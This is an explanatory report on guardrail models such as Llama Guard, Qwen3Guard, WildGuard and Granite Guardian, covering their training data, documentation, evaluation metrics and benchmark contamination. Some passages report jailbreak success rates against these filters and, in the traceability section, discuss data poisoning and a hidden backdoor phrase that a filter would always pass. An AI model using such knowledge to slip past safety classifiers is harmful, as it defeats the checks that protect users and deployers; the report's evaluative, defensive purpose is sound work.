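# Undocumented training of guardrail models and its effect on choosing, monitoring and replacing them

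## What is a guardrail model, and what should be known about its training?

A guardrail model is a separate trained model that judges the inputs or outputs of an AI system against a safety policy, a written statement of what the system should not accept or produce. An organisation that runs a chatbot or a help desk (the deployer) uses a guardrail alongside the main language model to catch harmful requests and answers. The companies and laboratories that train guardrails (the makers) include Meta with Llama Guard, Google with ShieldGemma, Alibaba with Qwen3Guard, IBM with Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute for AI with WildGuard. Other names for a guardrail model are guard model, safety classifier, content filter and safeguard.

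Most current guardrails are themselves language models. *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on training them more efficiently, describes this as the dominant approach and traces it to Llama Guard (2023). The safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrails, so deployers have many to choose from, but they usually had no part in training the one they pick.

### One request through a guardrail

A guardrail can stand before the main model, where it reads the user's request, or after it, where it reads the answer. Many deployers use both positions. Suppose a user types "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?", which Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, give as an example of a harmful prompt. Their software wraps the request in a template that defines a risk and asks whether the message is harmful, "Yes" or "No". The guardrail, like any language model, assigns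 a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software takes the 20 most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of all variants of "yes", does the same for "no", and computes

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the "yes" variants add up to 0.60 and the "no" variants to 0.20, the score is 0.75. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it. It would flag this request if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8. The deployer also decides whether a flag leads to a stock refusal, a log entry, or review by a person. If the request passes, the main model answers it, and the guardrail can then check the answer the same way.

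Guardrails differ in what they return. The OpenAI moderation model described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a separate score for each of eight harm categories. Qwen3Guard returns one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. As packaged by the software company Mozilla.ai (documentation page *Llama Guard*), Llama Guard 3 returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories, but no score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), from a rival maker, objects that text labels like these rule out fine adjustment of the threshold. This limit comes more from the interface than from the model, since a deployer who runs the model itself can often read the token probabilities behind the label, as Padhi and colleagues do. Only three of the 18 guardrails in *TRACE* explain their verdicts.

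### How it differs from safety training and keyword rules

Makers of the main model also train it to refuse harmful requests. This safety training changes the main model's own weights (the numbers it learns in training), whereas a guardrail leaves the main model unchanged and can be replaced separately. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) compared the two on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the roundabout style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. An unprotected model complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. With WildGuard as a filter, the figure fell to 2.4%, and a version of the model with safety training complied with 2.3%. Using both lowered the figure to 0.7%, but 1.7% of the harmless prompts were also refused. The comparison probably overstates how well WildGuard performs, because the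 test prompts and some of its training prompts come from the same research project. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter instead, 53.1% of the attacks succeeded.

Keyword rules are older and simpler. A rule that blocks the word "kill" also blocks the harmless question "How to kill a Python process?" But a keyword list can still compete with a guardrail that has no relevant training. When Han and colleagues tested how well tools recognise that a model has refused a request, a keyword list scored 71.0 on F1 (a measure explained below, with 100 as the best value). WildGuard scored 92.8, and the first Llama Guard, which Meta had not trained for that task, scored 62.9. A deployer can read a whole keyword list, but nobody can read a guardrail's rule from its weights, so the record of its training is the nearest substitute.

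### How a maker trains a guardrail

The maker starts by writing a policy that defines the harm categories. ShieldGemma has four, Llama Guard 3 has 14, and Alibaba's Qwen team lists nine in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The names alone are a poor guide to what the categories cover. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics", for example, covers the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures, which is much narrower than the name suggests. A deployer would therefore want the full definitions, including how borderline cases are treated.

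Next the maker needs examples, and harmful ones are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. When they used their existing model to choose samples for labelling, about 40% were harmful, against 3.4% of samples drawn at random. Makers also use language models to write examples. The Qwen team generated prompts from seed examples and keywords, and paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guardrail would not learn to flag prompts just for containing "make". It then used a translation model to translate the material into 15 more languages.

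The facts worth recording about training data are its sources and their dates, the share of each language, how much of the text is synthetic, and which models wrote it. Each can matter a great deal. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but thirteen languages supply about 95% of its training data. WildGuard's training set holds 86,759 items, of which 1,888 are prompts from real conversations with chatbots. When Han and colleagues trained the model without those prompts, F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of real user queries, but by only about two points on average across five public sets of prompts.

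People or models then label the examples. For Granite Guardian, three people independently labelled each item of the human-annotated data. Padhi and colleagues list 18 annotators, all from the United States. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 assign many of WildGuard's labels. When they checked 500 items against human judgement, the two agreed 92% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful and 82% on whether a response was. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on the labels. Human annotators also disagree with one another. On WildGuard's test set, their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, where 1 is perfect. A useful record would give the labelling instructions, who or what applied them, and how often the labellers agreed.

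The maker now fine-tunes a base model, that is, continues the training of an existing language model on the labelled examples. The deployer would want the name and version of that base model, and the mix of examples. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* the team describes how doubling the proportion of safe examples made the guardrail more permissive, so that it passed borderline items it had previously flagged. (A later passage of the same report, on two auxiliary models, has the relation the other way round, so even detailed documentation needs checking.)

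In the last step, the maker tests the guardrail on labelled items kept out of training and chooses a threshold or other setting. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raises F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowers it on Aegis, another set of prompts, from 91.4 to 76.0. The Qwen team's headline average uses the better mode for each test set, which a deployer with one setting and mixed traffic cannot do. A published score therefore means little unless the maker also reports the threshold or mode, the names of the test sets, and how it kept them apart from the training data.

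### Recall, precision and false positive rate

The table shows an invented guardrail that has judged 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items the guardrail flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the guardrail flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 62 on a scale of 100. With a lower threshold, the guardrail flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones.

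Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If the same guardrail, with the same recall and false positive rate, checks a million prompts of which 0.04% concern self-harm, it catches 320 of the 400 harmful prompts and flags almost 40,000 harmless ones, so precision drops below 1%. Public test sets contain a far higher share of harm. For example, 1,733 of the 3,021 items that Padhi and colleagues used from BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses, are harmful. A deployer who assumes that precision on such a test set will hold for live traffic will get far more false alarms than expected.

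### Contamination, distribution shift and lineage

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates scores because the test items are not new to the guardrail. Padhi and colleagues state that their comparison does not account for such overlap in the rival guardrails, and the contamination column in Mozilla.ai's table of results for *Llama Guard* is empty in every row.

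Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Markov and colleagues measured its effect on OpenAI's traffic using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is at best 1. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of the real traffic raised it to 0.621. The text surrounding a request can also differ from the training data. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied systems that attach retrieved documents to a user's question and found that five harmless Wikipedia documents flipped about 14% of the verdicts on requests, with an overall shift towards "safe".

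A model's lineage is the set of base models, teacher models and datasets used to build it. WildGuard's lineage includes a Mistral base model, GPT-4, and OpenAI's moderation service, which labeled the prompts from real conversations. That service scored an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in the comparison by Han and colleagues, so its errors could have passed into WildGuard through those labels. WildGuard scored 70.8 on the same set, which suggests that a model does not necessarily inherit all the weaknesses of the models used to train it.

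### Model cards and datasheets

Two formats exist for recording such facts. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document on a model's intended use, test results, decision thresholds and limits. One of their two sample cards described a detector of toxic comments, a forerunner of today's guardrails. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted the datasheet that comes with every component in the electronics industry to describe a dataset's motivation, composition, collection and recommended uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that datasheets are useful in practice because they record why someone cleaned or changed the data, so later users need not reconstruct those decisions from the lineage.

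Neither format guarantees that the information will be complete. Under the model card template, training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case developers should give a minimum, such as the data's distribution over relevant groups. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating these documents automatically, notes that evaluation and limitation sections are often missing or incomplete. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, summarises a survey by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card. Card authors filled in the training section comparatively often, but fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks, limitations and biases.

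### Two kinds of ignorance

A deployer may not know what went into a guardrail, or may not know what it can detect. These two gaps often occur together, but either can exist without the other, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Markov and colleagues had access to their own training data but did not foresee that their model would give high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign. People found the fault by probing the model before release. The team then found a likely explanation in the training data, where many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets, and adjusted the training mix. Han and colleagues had no access to the training data for OpenAI's moderation service but still showed that it missed most of the harmful prompts in their test set.

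Full documentation would not make a guardrail flawless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice, which a deployer has to find out.

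Missing documentation makes that harder because it removes the clues about where to look. Markov and colleagues report that only about 5% of their training samples were in languages other than English, and that they had not rigorously evaluated the model on such text. A deployer with Spanish-speaking users who reads this can test Spanish first. Without it, the deployer has to guess which languages, topics and writing styles the guardrail might be weak in.

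## What do the makers of guardrail models disclose?

Makers of guardrail models commonly publish the models' harm categories and some test scores, but they differ much more in what they reveal about training data. The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard's whole training set, so anyone can read its 86,759 items. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a sheet on the model behind the company's Moderation API, has one paragraph on training data.

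The table compares eight guardrails. Its entries for Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's Aegis guard are based on a survey of content filters, last updated in April 2025, in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

| Guardrail | Disclosed about training data and labels | Lineage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation-2024-09-26 (OpenAI) | General kinds of source; expert annotation and some synthetic text. Size, dates, language shares and synthetic share not stated in the 2026 sheet | GPT-4o, which OpenAI named in a 2024 blog post but not in the sheet | 13 categories, six of which also cover images |
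| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Training in how to apply a policy that the deployer writes | gpt-oss, in two sizes | Any written policy; text only |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Data from the Llama Guard 3 models; multilingual and multi-image data with human labels | Llama 4 Scout | 14 categories; eight languages |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Weights but no training set among the released items | Three sizes under the Gemma licence | Four categories; English |
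| Granite Guardian (IBM) | About 10,000 prompt-response pairs with human labels; synthetic text; five named public datasets | Granite 3.0 for the first version | Ten risks, including jailbreaks and errors in answers drawn from documents |
| Aegis guard (NVIDIA) | Weights and documentation among the released items | "LlamaGuard" in the model's full name; Llama licence | English |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Thirteen languages supply about 95% of the data; Qwen models voted on labels | Qwen3 | Nine categories; 119 languages and dialects |
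| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Full training set of 86,759 items, about 87% synthetic | Mistral 7B; labels from GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service | 13 categories; English |

Deployers can use the definitions of harm categories more directly than anything else the makers disclose. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for the company's newest guardrail, lists 14 categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the last covers abuse of tools that run code. The category "Specialized Advice" includes responses with specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a clinic can see that the guardrail may flag the answers its help desk exists to give. OpenAI's sheet classifies hateful content about a group such as chess players as harassment, because the hate category covers only protected groups.

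Definitions describe what the maker wanted the model to detect, which may differ from what it learned to detect. They can also describe the product imprecisely. Each of Meta's 14 definitions begins with "Responses that", although Llama Guard 4 also judges prompts.

### OpenAI's moderation model: a description in general terms

OpenAI released the model on 26 September 2024 and dated its four-page sheet 2 June 2026, about 20 months later. The sheet lists only general kinds of data source: publicly available information on the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The passage begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and nothing in the list is specific to guardrails.

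OpenAI builds the dataset in repeated rounds, using de-identified data from real use, active learning (in which the current model helps choose what people should label next), expert annotation, and synthetic text for particular purposes. The sheet doesn't give the size of the training set, any dates, the shares of different languages or synthetic text, the number of annotators, or the base model.

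For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its September 2024 blog post, which names the language model GPT-4o as the base, and to the 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues. That paper covers an earlier, text-only model with eight harm categories. The current model also handles images and has 13 categories, at least five of which the paper does not cover. OpenAI reports that the newer model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, so the share of non-English training samples has probably risen from the 5% of 2022, but the sheet gives no new figure.

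The test results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI gives one score per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A guardrail that guessed at random would score roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, so 0.637 is impressive if 2% of the items were threatening harassment and weak if 50% were. OpenAI mentions five test sets, among them tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, but it does not say which produced the scores or how much harmful content they contain. All the scores are for text, although six of the categories also apply to images, and OpenAI does not break them down by language.

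The service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, so OpenAI must have chosen a threshold for each flag. The sheet also omits these thresholds and doesn't recommend any. A deployer who relies on the flags accepts OpenAI's balance between missed harm and false alarms without knowing what it is. The deployer can set different thresholds on the scores, but needs labelled examples from its own traffic to do it well.

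OpenAI acknowledges two limits. The tests used datasets available at the model's release and "do not cover more recent datasets or models". It also warns that the model may treat otherwise identical sentences differently depending on which demographic group they mention. To reduce this bias, its researchers filled insulting sentence templates with the names of groups to make hateful examples, and with the names of objects, such as a black blanket, to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The sheet gives no other count of training examples, and this one is for an earlier version of the model.

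### What fuller disclosure shows

WildGuard's makers published enough for an outsider to work out what the model learned from. Han and colleagues describe four sources, and their counts add up as follows. (The first two rows both belong to the synthetic part.)

| Part of WildGuard's training set | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, about half of them with a response | 71,879 | 82.8% |
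| Difficult responses that GPT-4 wrote, and related prompts | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Prompts that annotators wrote for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Prompts from real conversations with chatbots | 1,888 | 2.2% |

The real conversations come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Han and colleagues name the eight models that wrote most of the responses. They produced jailbreaks by applying tactics people had used in real conversations to plain requests, both harmful and harmless. They added the GPT-4 material because a prototype often misjudged responses that comply with a request but add warnings.

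A deployer can search this dataset for its own subject. A pharmacy chain, for example, could count the questions about medicines and check how they are labelled before testing the model. This would show whether WildGuard was trained on any such questions, but the model could still handle them badly.

Even so, parts of WildGuard's training history remain undisclosed. Many of its labels came from GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service, neither of which was released with a comparable training set. Humans checked GPT-4's labels only for the synthetic data. Han and colleagues considered a check unnecessary for their other sources, including the 1,888 real prompts. Those prompts are the closest in the dataset to live traffic, but their labels come from the moderation service, a much weaker classifier than GPT-4. Because the data are public, a deployer could relabel those prompts in a few days.

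IBM discloses more about the human labelling for Granite Guardian. Padhi and colleagues collected labels in three rounds. In the first, they took the opening prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic, had three language models write responses, and sent 7,000 prompt-response pairs to annotators. For the second, they trained an early version of Granite Guardian on those labels, used it to score unlabelled pairs, and chose 1,000 with the least certain scores, 400 with scores that leaned unsafe and 600 with scores that leaned safe. The last round covered about 2,000 synthetic pairs.

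Padhi and colleagues print the annotators' instructions in full. An item counts as unsafe if it fits one of six categories, or if it is "unsafe by common-sense". The second test leaves much to each annotator's judgement, so it matters who the annotators were. A table lists the gender, education, ethnicity and home state of all 18, and most of their ages. Eight lived in Florida. A company that serves users in India or Nigeria can see from the table that nobody from those countries helped label the data.

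Agreement between annotators was lowest for jailbreaking, at 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses, while the figures for unethical behaviour were close to 0.89. The table does not name the statistic. If the annotators often disagreed about what a jailbreak is, the model learned that category from less consistent labels, and a deployer worried about jailbreaks has a reason to test it first.

For the synthetic data, Padhi and colleagues name the two Mixtral models that wrote the prompts and reproduce the instructions given to those models. They also name four public datasets used for the examples of answers that misuse retrieved documents. But their chapter on data does not give the total number of synthetic examples, so readers cannot calculate what share of the data is synthetic, as they can for WildGuard. There they also say little about how the final sample of jailbreaks was labelled,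 beyond describing the work as meticulous.

*UniGuard*, a guardrail paper from October 2026, shows why details about the generating model matter. The researchers used an uncensored model to write training examples because ordinary models refuse to produce much of the harmful material that a guardrail has to recognise. They warn that the examples may carry over biases from the source datasets, the generating model and the kinds of failure they asked it to imitate. They also argue that any release of the data or model should come with clear documentation and, where needed, restricted access, because the material contains harmful instructions.

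### Shared ancestors

WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard all used prompts from HH-RLHF, though no single account shows this. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the older Meta guardrail, describes the model's English training data as responses by Llama 2 and Llama 3 to HH-RLHF prompts. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues also adapted one of their instructions for generating harmless prompts from the WildGuard paper, and both teams divided harm into the same four broad areas: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

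Guardrail models from different companies may look independent and still have learned from the same questions. A deployer who runs two guardrails, hoping the second will catch what the first misses, then has reason to check whether they make the same mistakes before counting the second as a separate layer of protection. The overlap doesn't prove that they do, since their labels, base models and other training data differ. Without named sources, nobody outside the companies would have reason to suspect the overlap.

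### How the record spreads out over successive versions

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as the company's latest safeguard model. To find out what it was trained on, a deployer has to work back through the documentation for older models.

Meta built Llama Guard 4 12B from Llama 4 Scout. Some of Scout's layers each contain seventeen smaller networks, called experts, of which one processes every input and the other sixteen each process only some. Meta says it removed the sixteen and kept the shared one, which made the model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. According to the copy of the model card on DeepInfra's page *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta then trained the model for safety classification on a blend of data from the Llama Guard 3 models. NVIDIA also hosts the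 model, and its page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* adds that the data has three text-only examples for every one with images.

A deployer has to consult the documentation for Llama Guard 3 to learn what the older data contains. In Microsoft's reproduction of that documentation, Meta says it started with the English data of the first Llama Guard and collected more human and synthetic data to cover new categories, other languages and the use of software tools. Llama Guard 3 supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 links to that list instead of repeating it.

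These pages can also give different impressions of how the training data was made. NVIDIA lists the labelling method for Llama Guard 4 as "Human", while the older documentation mentions synthetic data. Both may be right, since people can label text that a machine wrote. But a deployer who reads only NVIDIA's entry could easily conclude that people also wrote all the examples.

The documentation for later versions of Granite Guardian also relies on earlier documents. IBM introduced the first version in October 2024. According to the summary on its card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, the training data combine human annotations with synthetic data informed by internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). The summary in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026), published 18 months later, uses the same wording and links to the Granite Guardian paper,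 although the model had by then gained a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A deployer cannot tell from the summary alone which of the training data described in 2024 are still in use.

IBM clearly documented what changed in one intermediate version, 3.2. According to a copy of its model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers removed about 30% of the parameters from version 3.1 and retrained the smaller model on the same data. In a comparison on the software provider Ollama's page, version 4.1 has an F1 of 0.79 on safety tests outside the training distribution, slightly below version 3.3's 0.81, but is much better at following detailed instructions. Publishing this small decline helps deployers who use the guardrail mainly for safety and might otherwise assume that the newest version is better at everything.

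On its product page *Granite trust, safety and security*, IBM contrasts Granite with "open" models that come with weights alone, and claims extensive transparency about training data sources. The 2024 paper largely supports this claim for the first Granite Guardian. For later versions, whether the claim holds depends on how much of that paper still applies.

### What the Columbia Convening found

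Deployers and researchers have described what they find missing from such documents. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François and colleagues published the results in 2025. The group includes staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, which all have guardrails in the survey.

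The organisers already favoured openness. Mozilla and Columbia, which funded the event, had coordinated a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, so the general conclusion that openness can make AI safer is unsurprising. The survey of filters is better evidence because readers can check each entry.

François and colleagues compare 20 filters, counting different sizes of the same model separately. For four of them, mostly software toolkits, the question of what the maker released does not apply. Eight of the other 16, all from Meta or Google, came with weights only. Another four came with weights and documentation. The last four, WildGuard, MD-Judge, Beaver-Dam-7B and the HarmBench classifier, also came with their training data.

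These labels are rough. Llama Guard 3 gets no credit for documentation, even though the same table cites its model card for test results. The entry for NVIDIA's Aegis guard mentions no training data, but another table in the proceedings lists a public Aegis dataset of about 11,000 hand-annotated exchanges. The count is a fair guide to how rarely makers release a dataset with a guardrail, but it is less reliable for any single model.

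François and colleagues offer the 16 columns of their table as a template for standard documentation, because developers had told them that filters are hard to compare. The columns include the licence, languages, harm categories, size, form of output, and whether the filter explains its verdicts. No column covers where the training data came from, who labelled them or which models were used to make them, so a maker could complete the whole template without disclosing any of this.

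The complaints in the chapter on filters follow the same pattern. François and colleagues call the lack of comprehensive guidance on choosing and using filters a major hurdle. They also find that most filters handle only text or images and few languages, and that a filter trained on plain text may do badly on conversations. There is no common way to test filters, so developers have to find weaknesses themselves. François and colleagues give the example of Perspective API, Google's classifier for toxic comments, which appears to block more content in German than in other languages. Developers at the convening also wanted to know why a filter blocks a particular message, and to be able to adjust thresholds, policies and exceptions.

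In an earlier chapter, on what existing definitions of safety leave out, François and colleagues call for traceability. This means tracking and documenting everything that goes into a system during development, including its data sources and the people who worked on it. Builders of safety-critical systems already do this to show that nobody has compromised any part of the process. For large AI models, the proceedings link the lack of traceability to two kinds of attack. Outsiders can plant harmful examples in data collected from the web, and a model can contain hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

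François and colleagues make this argument about the large general models that AI products are built on, not about guardrails in particular. It reasonably extends to guardrails, because most of them currently start from such a model and inherit whatever is in it. A planted weakness in a guardrail could also be especially useful to an attacker, who would only need a phrase that the filter always passes. The proceedings report no case of this in a guardrail, so for now the risk is inferred from how such a weakness would work.

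Traceability requires that the people responsible for judging whether a model is fit for use can see the information about it. The maker does not have to publish everything. According to the proceedings, the information could be public for an open model or available through audits for a closed one.

The roadmap from the convening sets out five research areas: public participation in safety tools, the future of content filters, shared open-source tools, the risks of AI agents, and harms missing from current definitions of safety. For filters, François and colleagues suggest a practical "cookbook" for developers, coverage of more languages and kinds of media, more control for deployers, and explanations of the filters' verdicts.

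### A guardrail that reads the deployer's own policy

One later release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, meets several of these wishes. OpenAI worked on it with ROOST, a project that Columbia and Mozilla had since launched to build open-source safety tools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, ROOST helped to identify what developers needed, test the model and write developer documentation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two text-only models with open weights, which read a policy that the deployer supplies, reason about how it applies and label the content.

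Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that an ordinary guardrail learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples, and that changing the policy usually means retraining the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer changes the policy by rewriting it. This removes one uncertainty about training, because the deployer doesn't have to guess how the maker defined each harm.

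It is also uncertain how well the model applies an unfamiliar policy, because that depends on the kinds of policy and content in its training data. TechInformed reports that the model did better than its base model on OpenAI's test of accuracy across several policies, but that OpenAI expects large conventional classifiers to do better on some complex risks. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because it is internal.

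The written reasoning also has limits as an explanation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) examines, among other safety challenges, hallucinated chains of thought, which are reasoning that contains invented material. As with Llama Guard 4, a deployer who wants to know about the base model has to consult a second document. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the first stage of training and the later training for reasoning in separate parts.

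### Open-weight and hosted guardrails

A deployer can download an open-weight guardrail such as ShieldGemma and run it on its own machines. A hosted guardrail, such as OpenAI's moderation model, runs on the maker's servers, to which the deployer sends text or images. Neither arrangement guarantees information about training. ShieldGemma's weights are public, but a deployer cannot determine from them how much of the training text was German or what instructions the annotators received.

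Having the weights does let a deployer learn more by experiment. It can run as many tests as its hardware permits, whereas OpenAI limits the rate of requests to its free service. The deployer can also test confidential examples without sending them to another company, and keep an exact copy of the version it tested, which François and colleagues count as a protection against unexpected updates. With a hosted model, the deployer depends on the maker to keep old versions available and to announce changes.

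Some hosted services also do not return probability scores. François and colleagues note that the area under the precision-recall curve could not be calculated for Microsoft's Azure API or GPT-4 because neither gave developers these scores. A deployer therefore could not compare the two services with other guardrails across all thresholds. OpenAI's moderation service does return scores.

Makers of hosted guardrails also have a privacy reason to withhold training data, which matters less to other makers. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on de-identified data from real use. Markov and colleagues had found that such data improved the detection of self-harm far more than public or synthetic examples did. The most useful training data may therefore be the hardest to publish, because they come from users' private messages. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the messages, but it hardly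 explains why makers leave out dates, the share of each language or the number of annotators.

Deployers take on more of the responsibility when a model's weights are open. Under the licence in its model card, Meta provides Llama Guard 4 "as is", and users are solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The licence also requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to build and distribute another AI model to begin that model's name with "Llama". Later users can then see that the new model was built using Llama, but the name alone does not show which Llama model or which data went into it.

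Meta offers the weights of Llama Guard 4 for download and has also built the model into its own hosted moderation service, while other companies run copies for their customers. The same model card covers all these deployments, but only deployers who hold the weights can be sure they are running the model it describes.

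## Can a benchmark score guide the choice when the training data are unknown?

A deployer who cannot find out what data a guardrail was trained on will probably compare test scores instead. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team reports that its 8B model (8 billion parameters) has an F1 of 100.0 in strict mode on prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The model may recognise harmful requests in general, in which case the deployer can expect good results on its own traffic. But it may have been trained on these requests or very similar ones, in which case the score is a poor guide to how it handles requests it has never seen. HarmBench's prompts are also all harmful, so a guardrail that flagged every message would score 100 too.

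*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination can survive the deletion of duplicates, because paraphrases, discussions of the test questions and synthetic data can carry the same information. This applies to guardrails in particular, since makers often have a language model write training prompts from a few seed examples. If the seeds came from a public test set, the training data could closely resemble the test without sharing a sentence with it. The Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples, but did not identify the sources or the seeds in its account of the data.

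### Ten guardrails on public and novel prompts

One way to separate general skill from familiarity is to add prompts that no guardrail can have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open-weight guardrails from seven organisations this way. Of the 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: the benchmark JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary user messages from the OpenAssistant project. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and calls them novel. Young labelled 135 of these as prompts a guardrail should flag and ten as prompts it should pass.

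Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy (the share of prompts judged correctly) at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. But Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the novel ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 points.

The table gives Young's accuracy figures for the nine guardrails in that comparison. The last two columns are estimates calculated from Young's totals, assuming each guardrail was as accurate on the ten harmless novel prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

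| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful public prompts flagged (estimate) | Harmful novel prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
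| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The overall figure of 85.3% depends on how many prompts of each kind Young included. If p is the share of public prompts, then

91.0p + 33.8(1 − p) = 85.3,

which gives p = 51.5 / 57.2, or 90%. This matches the counts, since 1,300 of 1,445 is also 90%. With equal numbers of public and novel prompts, the same model would score (91.0 + 33.8) / 2, or about 62%. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B would then score about 66% and take the lead. It overtakes Qwen3Guard as soon as novel prompts make up about a third of the total.

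These figures show that a deployer could reverse the order of the top two guardrails by changing the mix of prompts, without changing the guardrails. They are not forecasts for live traffic, because live traffic is mostly harmless and 93% of Young's novel prompts count as harmful.

### Does the gap point to contamination?

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's fall reflects overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly contamination, but acknowledges that contamination is unproven. Several other explanations are worth checking.

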